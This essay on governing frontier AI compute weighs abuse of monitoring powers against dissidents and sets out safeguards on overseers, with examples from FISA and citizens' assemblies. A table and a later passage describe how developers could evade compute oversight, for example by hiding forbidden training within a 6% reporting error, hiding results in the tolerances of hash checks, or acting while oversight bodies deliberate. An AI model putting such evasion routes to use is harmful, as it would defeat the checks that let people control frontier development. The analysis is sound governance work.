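Suppose 12 university researchers use 64 H100 chips to analyse leaked police files, and their findings embarrass the government. They have never tried to build a frontier model. But the draft treaty covers anyone with more than 16 H100s, so their chips have to be at a registered site, and the national agency keeps records of what the chips do.

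Those records could reveal who is working on what. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log their computing for auditors, and its sample log lists the user, model, data and chip-hours for each job. With a similar log, the police could identify the researchers working on the files. Officials could also order the chips switched off for a "safety inspection" just before an election.

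The ban on regulators building AI wouldn't help, because the police don't need advanced AI to arrest 12 people. A sunset clause would probably take effect too late. If a body outside the country had to approve any order to disable chips, it could keep the group's computers running but couldn't prevent the arrests. A court could throw out the logs as evidence if its judges didn't fear the government. Published inspection figures might show that officials had visited a 64-chip site five times in a month, and journalists and other member states could at least ask why.

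Hashes would keep foreign inspectors from learning about the police files. But the method requires the operator to keep the original data in case inspectors ask for it, and the police could seize that archive under national law. The method could therefore make the group less safe at home. The operator could encrypt the archive and give part of the key to a body abroad, so that nobody in the country could open it alone. The police could still pressure the researchers, however.

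The most reliable protection would be to leave the group out of the system. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to computing on the scale of thousands of advanced chips, partly to prevent overreach. Under that limit, the agency would have no logs about the group to misuse.

The treaty could also prohibit misuse of monitoring data, and other members could stop selling chips to a government that broke this rule. That might deter a small country, but not the United States or China, which could veto the penalty.

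### What violators gain from each limit

Exempting the dissidents' 64 chips would also exempt anyone else with a small cluster. At the H100 rate used earlier, 1,000 chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 12 days and 10^26 in more than three years. Exempting clusters of this size would make the draft's ban unenforceable but would do little to weaken a rule aimed at much larger training runs.

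The other safeguards open gaps too:

| Limit on the overseer | How a violator could exploit it | What might narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can't build AI | Use a method its staff don't understand | Independent experts and public research |
| Several bodies must approve action | Finish the forbidden work while they argue | A short emergency freeze, with review afterwards |
| Powers expire | Prepare in secret for the expiry date | Renew intrusive powers separately from the ban |
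| Decisions are public | Learn how inspectors detect cheating | Delayed publication |
| Inspectors see only hashes | Hide results in the small mismatches that checks allow | Exactly repeatable calculations |

Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies could cheat on almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody effectively monitors. He wants companies to report how they divide their computing between research and customers, and outside auditors to check the reports. Dean and Larsen think extra measures could keep the error in such reports to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat.

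Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule being enforced. A company with a million H100s that hid forbidden training within the full 6% would have the equivalent of 60,000 chips for it, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about 19 days. That would be a disaster if one forbidden model could kill everyone. It could be tolerable under a law that only aims to slow an industry down, because the company would still have to use the other 94% as agreed. People who want a gradual slowdown can therefore accept tighter limits on the overseer than people who want a ban with no exceptions.

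### Who should decide

The first step in Amodei's original plan was for companies to admit embedded evaluators voluntarily. Karpf objects that the banking supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent are present only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees working beside them, he expects they would eventually apply for jobs there. If Anthropic's backers paid them equally well, they would have a reason to please the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it.

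Amodei's later call for binding law addresses the point about force but not the one about pay. A government could remove the company's control over evaluators' salaries by charging every developer a fee and choosing the evaluators itself, but evaluators could still hope for a job at the company.

States can enforce rules, but they have their own conflict of interest, because they want military power and dislike critics. The draft treaty would also let two governments decide for everyone else.

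In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, (2026) propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Like Carlsmith, they think rivals may prefer a shared slowdown to a race. They think this would require a reliable way for rivals to check on one another and a witness that all of them believe, but not a world regulator. Evaluators who work for the companies and judge them by the companies' own thresholds can't reassure a rival government. An assembly that represents humanity's diversity might be more believable, because its members would have less to gain from either side winning.

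In 2021 organisers chose 100 people by lottery for a global assembly on climate change, and Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that a new one was being set up. Random selection partly answers the Cosmos Institute's complaint that activists and professionals dominate public participation, although people can decline the invitation. But if a global assembly chose 100 members in proportion to population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. The US government would be unlikely to let such a body overrule it, and members from dictatorships might be afraid to say what they thought.

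An assembly also depends on others to act on its recommendations. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended relaxing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, 150 citizens drew up 149 climate proposals, but the government weakened or dropped many of them. The members later gave the government's response an average score of 3.3 out of 10.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it should accept. Slow deliberation helps with those judgments but not with diagnosing an urgent technical failure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* proposes focusing on lasting democratic publics rather than temporary assemblies. Being temporary is a real weakness in Landemore's idea as a check on an overseer, because newspapers,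 unions and opposition parties can still notice an abuse two years after an assembly has disbanded.

A citizens' assembly therefore looks more useful as one part of a system that divides power than as the body in charge of the whole system. It could recommend an acceptable level of risk and, when intrusive powers were about to expire, advise on whether to renew them. Unlike the agency's staff, its members wouldn't lose their jobs if the powers ended.

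### Safeguards that exist only on paper

These safeguards are also rules, so they can fail in the same ways as weak rules for AI companies. An agency could have a tribunal, an ethics board and an annual report without becoming any harder to abuse. Such symbolic compliance could do harm if voters or governments accepted a more powerful agency because they believed the safeguards worked.

American surveillance is a fairly close example. A special court approved the bulk collection of phone records under Section 215, in secret and after hearing only the government's side. After the leaks in 2013, President Obama pointed to the court as one of the programme's safeguards. From 1979 to 2012 the court had rejected 11 of more than 33,900 surveillance requests. Its presiding judge said that about a quarter of requests in one three-month period had changed substantially during review, so the low rejection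 rate doesn't prove the court was useless. But the public couldn't tell whether the court was careful or compliant, and its existence alone was too little evidence to justify feeling reassured.

A safeguard on oversight powers deserves trust if an abusive request would probably fail, and showing this takes much the same kind of evidence as an AI safety test. Auditors could send the agency a realistic but improper request, such as one for a newspaper's computing records, and see whether anyone refused it. A high refusal rate for real requests would be weaker evidence, because officials might raise the rate by submitting requests they expected to be refused.

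Safeguards can also stop working after people have come to rely on them. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews US counter-terrorism surveillance. That left the board with too few members to conduct its usual business, but the surveillance continued. A treaty could instead suspend the agency's most intrusive powers whenever its tribunal or oversight board couldn't function. Governments that wanted the inspections would then have a reason to keep the safeguards working. Because violators might sabotage the safeguards to avoid inspection, the treaty would also need a quick way to replace missing members.
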